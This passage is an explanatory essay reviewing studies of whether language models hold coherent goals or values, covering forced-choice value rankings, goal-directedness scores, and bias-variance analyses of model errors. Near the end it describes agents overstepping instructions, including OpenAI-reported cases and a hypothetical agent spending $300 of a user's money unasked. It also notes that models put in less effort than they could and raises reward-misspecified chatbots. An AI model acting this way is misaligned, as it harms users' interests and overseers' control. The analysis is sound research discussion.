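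The finding that attracted most attention was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives from eleven countries. When a four-point scale forced it to choose a side, it again favoured some countries. A five-point scale added a no-preference option, which the model chose in every comparison. It may have learned that this is the polite answer. Still, the forced ranking is poor evidence that the model values Japanese lives above American ones, since it stopped expressing any such preference when it had a neutral option.

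Smaller changes also affect models' responses. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its words, a model's responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other research in which the consistency of models' values depended heavily on how researchers asked about them.

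*Incoherent Values?*, the study with the graded statements, found that models' preferences are still often inconsistent. Each series had seven versions of an outcome, from least to most attractive, and the researchers compared all seven with the same unrelated statement. A consistent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. GPT-5.4 did so in 41.3% of cases when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is harsh, because a single tiny dip counts as a failure, but the results make it hard to say that preferences simply become more coherent as models grow.

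*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, a study from August 2026, found that the judgments models make on a user's behalf are inconsistent with one another. For example, if a model with a stable picture of what its user wants estimates that one flat is worth $1,200 a month to the user and another $1,000, it should also estimate that the user would need $200 a month to accept the second instead of the first. These judgments are about the user's preferences, so the result isn't evidence about the model's own, but it is a reason to be careful with any utility function that researchers extract by asking models for numbers.

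The most telling evidence is still Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models don't work harder for outcomes they rank highly, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. Judges did, however, prefer the writing of a model told it was a "world-class" writer over that of one told it was a "skilled" writer 61.2% of the time. A model may still have goals that weren't on these lists of outcomes.

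### How hard do models try?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked at effort directly, using a goal that they gave the models. Poor results can come from lack of ability or lack of effort, and they wanted to separate the two. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

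In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, though each measurement was slightly off. Towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 centimetres. Suppose a model, when tested on measuring alone, is accurate enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures less accurately could score 1 with shorter towers if it used its full ability.

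Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on four such tasks, with 30 runs of each version. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Urging a model in its instructions to "really go for it" narrowed the gap slightly but did not close it.

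Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others and to rebuild a tower after it fell. Persistence therefore looks like a fairly general trait of a model, which fits the idea that training can strengthen it. But these models did not always persist, even when they had the ability to do the task. They date from before April 2025, and today's agents, which can work through a day's worth of programming, may well be more persistent.

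It isn't clear why the models stopped measuring. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful work. If so, a low score could be a sign of another learned goal. It could equally mean that the model lost track of what it was doing. The experiment measured only how well models pursued the goal in their instructions, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

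The grid-crossing model that picked up useless keys was a similar mixture. Arghal and colleagues found that it performed well when they changed the grid without making it harder, or when they added a subgoal along the way.

### Steady aims or scattered mistakes?

If training gives models goals that nobody specified, their failures should have a pattern. The CoinRun agent always failed in the same direction. A system without a consistent goal would fail in many directions, and Hägele and colleagues measured which kind of failure is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

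error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. Suppose three systems each set the heating four times for an owner who wants exactly 20 degrees:

| Temperatures chosen | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
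| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 19.9, 20.1, 19.9, 20.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The system that always chooses 23 might be pursuing a goal of its own, but the one that swings between 17 and 23 doesn't seem to pursue any one goal for long.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually repeating each question or task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Size had a less consistent effect. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were steadier than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as scattered or slightly more so.

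Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

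RobertM raises the serious objection that error-incoherence is a fraction, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. The system that always came within a tenth of a degree gets the maximum score of 1, even though its owner would be very happy with it. A very powerful AI could likewise be highly "incoherent" and still achieve its goals nearly all the time. RobertM also points out that a model may be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to do better, so bias needn't come from a wrong goal. The researchers agreed in their replies that their use of "coherence" had caused confusion, but maintained that mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next are less dangerous than mistakes that are all in the same direction. That seems right for mistakes of the same size.

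The link with longer reasoning may also have a simpler explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

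The tests also had agreed right answers, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks for which they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. The research assistant that loved clear results and a chatbot that learned to collect thumbs-ups would both be examples. Their results make it less likely that an ordinary mistake on a long task reflects a hidden final goal, but can't rule out a goal that would show itself only when a model had something to gain.

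### When an agent does too much

*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its agents went beyond their instructions. An agent can overstep by trying too hard to do what someone asked, so these cases don't necessarily show that the agents had goals of their own.

Imagine that a woman asks an agent to book a table for her mother's birthday. The restaurant takes bookings only from members, so the agent spends $300 of her money on a membership. Nobody told it to do that, and she would have said no. But everything it did was a means to getting the table she asked for. It had learned to finish the job, but it either hadn't learned the limits a sensible person would take for granted or had given them too little weight.

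An agent that tries too hard can therefore have learned a different goal from the one it was given. The user wanted a table at a reasonable price, and the agent pursued a table at almost any price. We would expect this if developers reward agents for completing tasks and rarely test what they are willing to do along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably count such behaviour as evidence for their view, since they say training will produce this kind of persistence. But it doesn't support the further claim that the agent wants something other than what people ask of it.

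We would have to change the task to tell which explanation is right, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin. If the woman cancels the dinner and the agent immediately tries to get her money back, the membership was probably only a means to the table. If it keeps the membership, and later buys another when it is supposed to be doing her taxes, it may have learned in training to pursue memberships for their own sake.
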